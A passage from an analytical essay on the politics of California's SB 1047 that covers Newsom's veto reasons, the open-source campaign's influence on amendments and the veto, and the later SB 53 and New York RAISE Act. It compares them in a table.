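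The bill could have stopped some future open releases, but only of models whose developers could not show that they were reasonably safe. To publish a model above the threshold, Meta would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable a catastrophe. Safeguards that users can remove would not have counted for much, so Meta would have needed evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities even after fine-tuning. Without that evidence, it would have had to keep the weights private or risk a lawsuit. If it kept them private, small developers would have lost a free model to build on. Whether blocking such releases is a defect depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and the two sides had disagreed about that since 2023.

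### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention open source, start-ups, model weights, shutdown or liability. Newsom gave three main reasons for the veto. First, the bill identified dangerous models by their cost and computing power, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". Second, it ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something harmless but not to a smaller one making critical decisions with sensitive data. Third, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

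The second reason is close to the campaign's familiar case for regulating uses instead of models. The first resembles the campaign's criticism of compute thresholds, but it implies that a law should cover smaller, specialised models. The campaign would not have wanted that, because such a law would have affected far more open developers than SB 1047.

Newsom also rejected several of the opponents' claims. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Ramaswamy had called the bill unnecessary, but Newsom disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He also thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, although OpenAI had wanted to leave the subject to Washington. Wiener complained that the governor had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough (Senator Scott Wiener's office).

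The veto message is probably not a full account of Newsom's reasons. At a Salesforce conference on 17 September, he said he was worried about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024). *Will Silicon Valley's AI future shift?* (Crowley, 2024) reports that he was talking about the open-source community in particular. So Newsom had the campaign's argument in mind twelve days before the veto but did not use it to justify the veto. He may have found it less persuasive by then, or preferred reasons that would not make him look like an ally of Meta.

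### The campaign's share of the amendments and the veto

The campaign has a good claim to credit for some of the amendments. Wiener promised changes in early June after a town hall and a meeting with start-up founders, when critics including partners at Andreessen Horowitz had become more vocal (Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*). The changes then matched specific requests. In August he said he had already made significant amendments "to accommodate the unique needs of the open-source community" (Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*). His statement is good evidence of the campaign's influence, although he had a reason to advertise his concessions, since he also wanted to show Newsom that he had satisfied his critics.

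Other groups had a larger part in the August package. Wiener said he had accepted a number of Anthropic's proposals, and Anthropic had objected to the new regulator and to penalties before any harm occurred. The Chamber of Commerce had attacked the shutdown clause as well. For the limits on shutdown and fine-tuning, suppose the chance of getting them was 95 percent with the campaign and 40 percent without it. The campaign's share is then:

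1 − 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.58, or about 58 percent

This share is high because the bill's drafters would have had less reason to change those clauses if no open developer had complained. A fair share for the removal of the Frontier Model Division would be much lower.

Inaction was enough to stop licensing in Congress, but a California bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time. Newsom also signed most of the bills he received, including more than a dozen on AI in the month he vetoed SB 1047. The bill's opponents therefore had to persuade him to act, and the veto was a real achievement for whoever did so.

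It was not necessarily the campaign's. Google, OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce, Pelosi and eight members of Congress also wanted a veto, and Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. A governor with that many AI companies in his state had reason to hesitate even if all of them had kept their models closed. On the other hand, the House Democrats relied partly on the argument about open source, and the campaign had spent more than a year spreading it. If the chance of a veto was 70 percent with the campaign and between 50 and 60 percent without it, the campaign's share is between:

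1 − 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.14 and 1 − 0.50 / 0.70 ≈ 0.29

On these figures, which are illustrative like the earlier ones, the campaign did more to change the bill than to kill it. Its success in winning amendments may even have made a veto harder to justify on the campaign's own grounds, because by September the bill already addressed the simplest objections about open models. After the veto, Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom on X for choosing "freedom to compute" over "safetyism", according to Roll Call, but that phrase describes Andreessen's position better than the governor's.

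### The expert report of 2025

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help him design better rules. Li had her own interest in the subject. Her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its investors. Her group nonetheless did not oppose regulation.

Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders who test models get legal protection, that employees be able to report dangers, and that the state collect reports of incidents. They considered training compute a useful measure but thought legislators should usually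 combine it with others. They did not propose restrictions on publishing weights.

Five of the report's contributors had also worked on the 2024 academic paper that turned marginal risk into a method. They were Percy Liang, Daniel Ho, Dawn Song, Daniel Zhang and Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers. All but Song were at Stanford. This overlap links the report closely to the earlier debate, but Newsom may have chosen them for their expertise rather than their views on open models, and Li and several of the others worked at Stanford.

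The report was closer to the position of the academics and non-profits who had asked for compulsory transparency in 2023 than to that of the investors. Ng had opposed reporting requirements for model developers, and California was about to adopt some.

### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office presented it as enacting the experts' recommendations. The law has applied since January 2026.

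The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report for each new model. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have to publish only a basic transparency report. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no specific safety standard and only requires developers to disclose how they handle these risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise concerns.

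New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 because it would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with terms like California's. It will apply from January 2027.

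None of these measures exempts open models, but they affect open release very differently:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with the full duties | Any that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Above 10^26 FLOP, with revenues over $500 million | Much as in SB 53 |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with disclosure | Allowed, with disclosure |
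| Ability to shut a model down | Required for models the developer controls | Not required | Not required |
| Responsibility for copies that others modify | Reasonable care to prevent catastrophe | No general duty | No general duty |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still publish its weights, because it must disclose its tests but need not prove that nobody can misuse the model. Volunteer projects use far less compute than the threshold, and so does the Chinese model GLM-5, judging by its reported training. A small company that trained a frontier model would be exempt from the heavier duties under the revenue test, whether or not it published the weights.

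Wiener got SB 53 passed by dropping the clauses that open developers had feared most. He also dropped the audits, the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the large fines, all of which closed developers had opposed too. SB 53 therefore shows that California's leaders had changed their view of what they could pass, but not which group of opponents had changed their minds.

Congress could still undo both laws, since the bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September 2026 would override state rules on AI.
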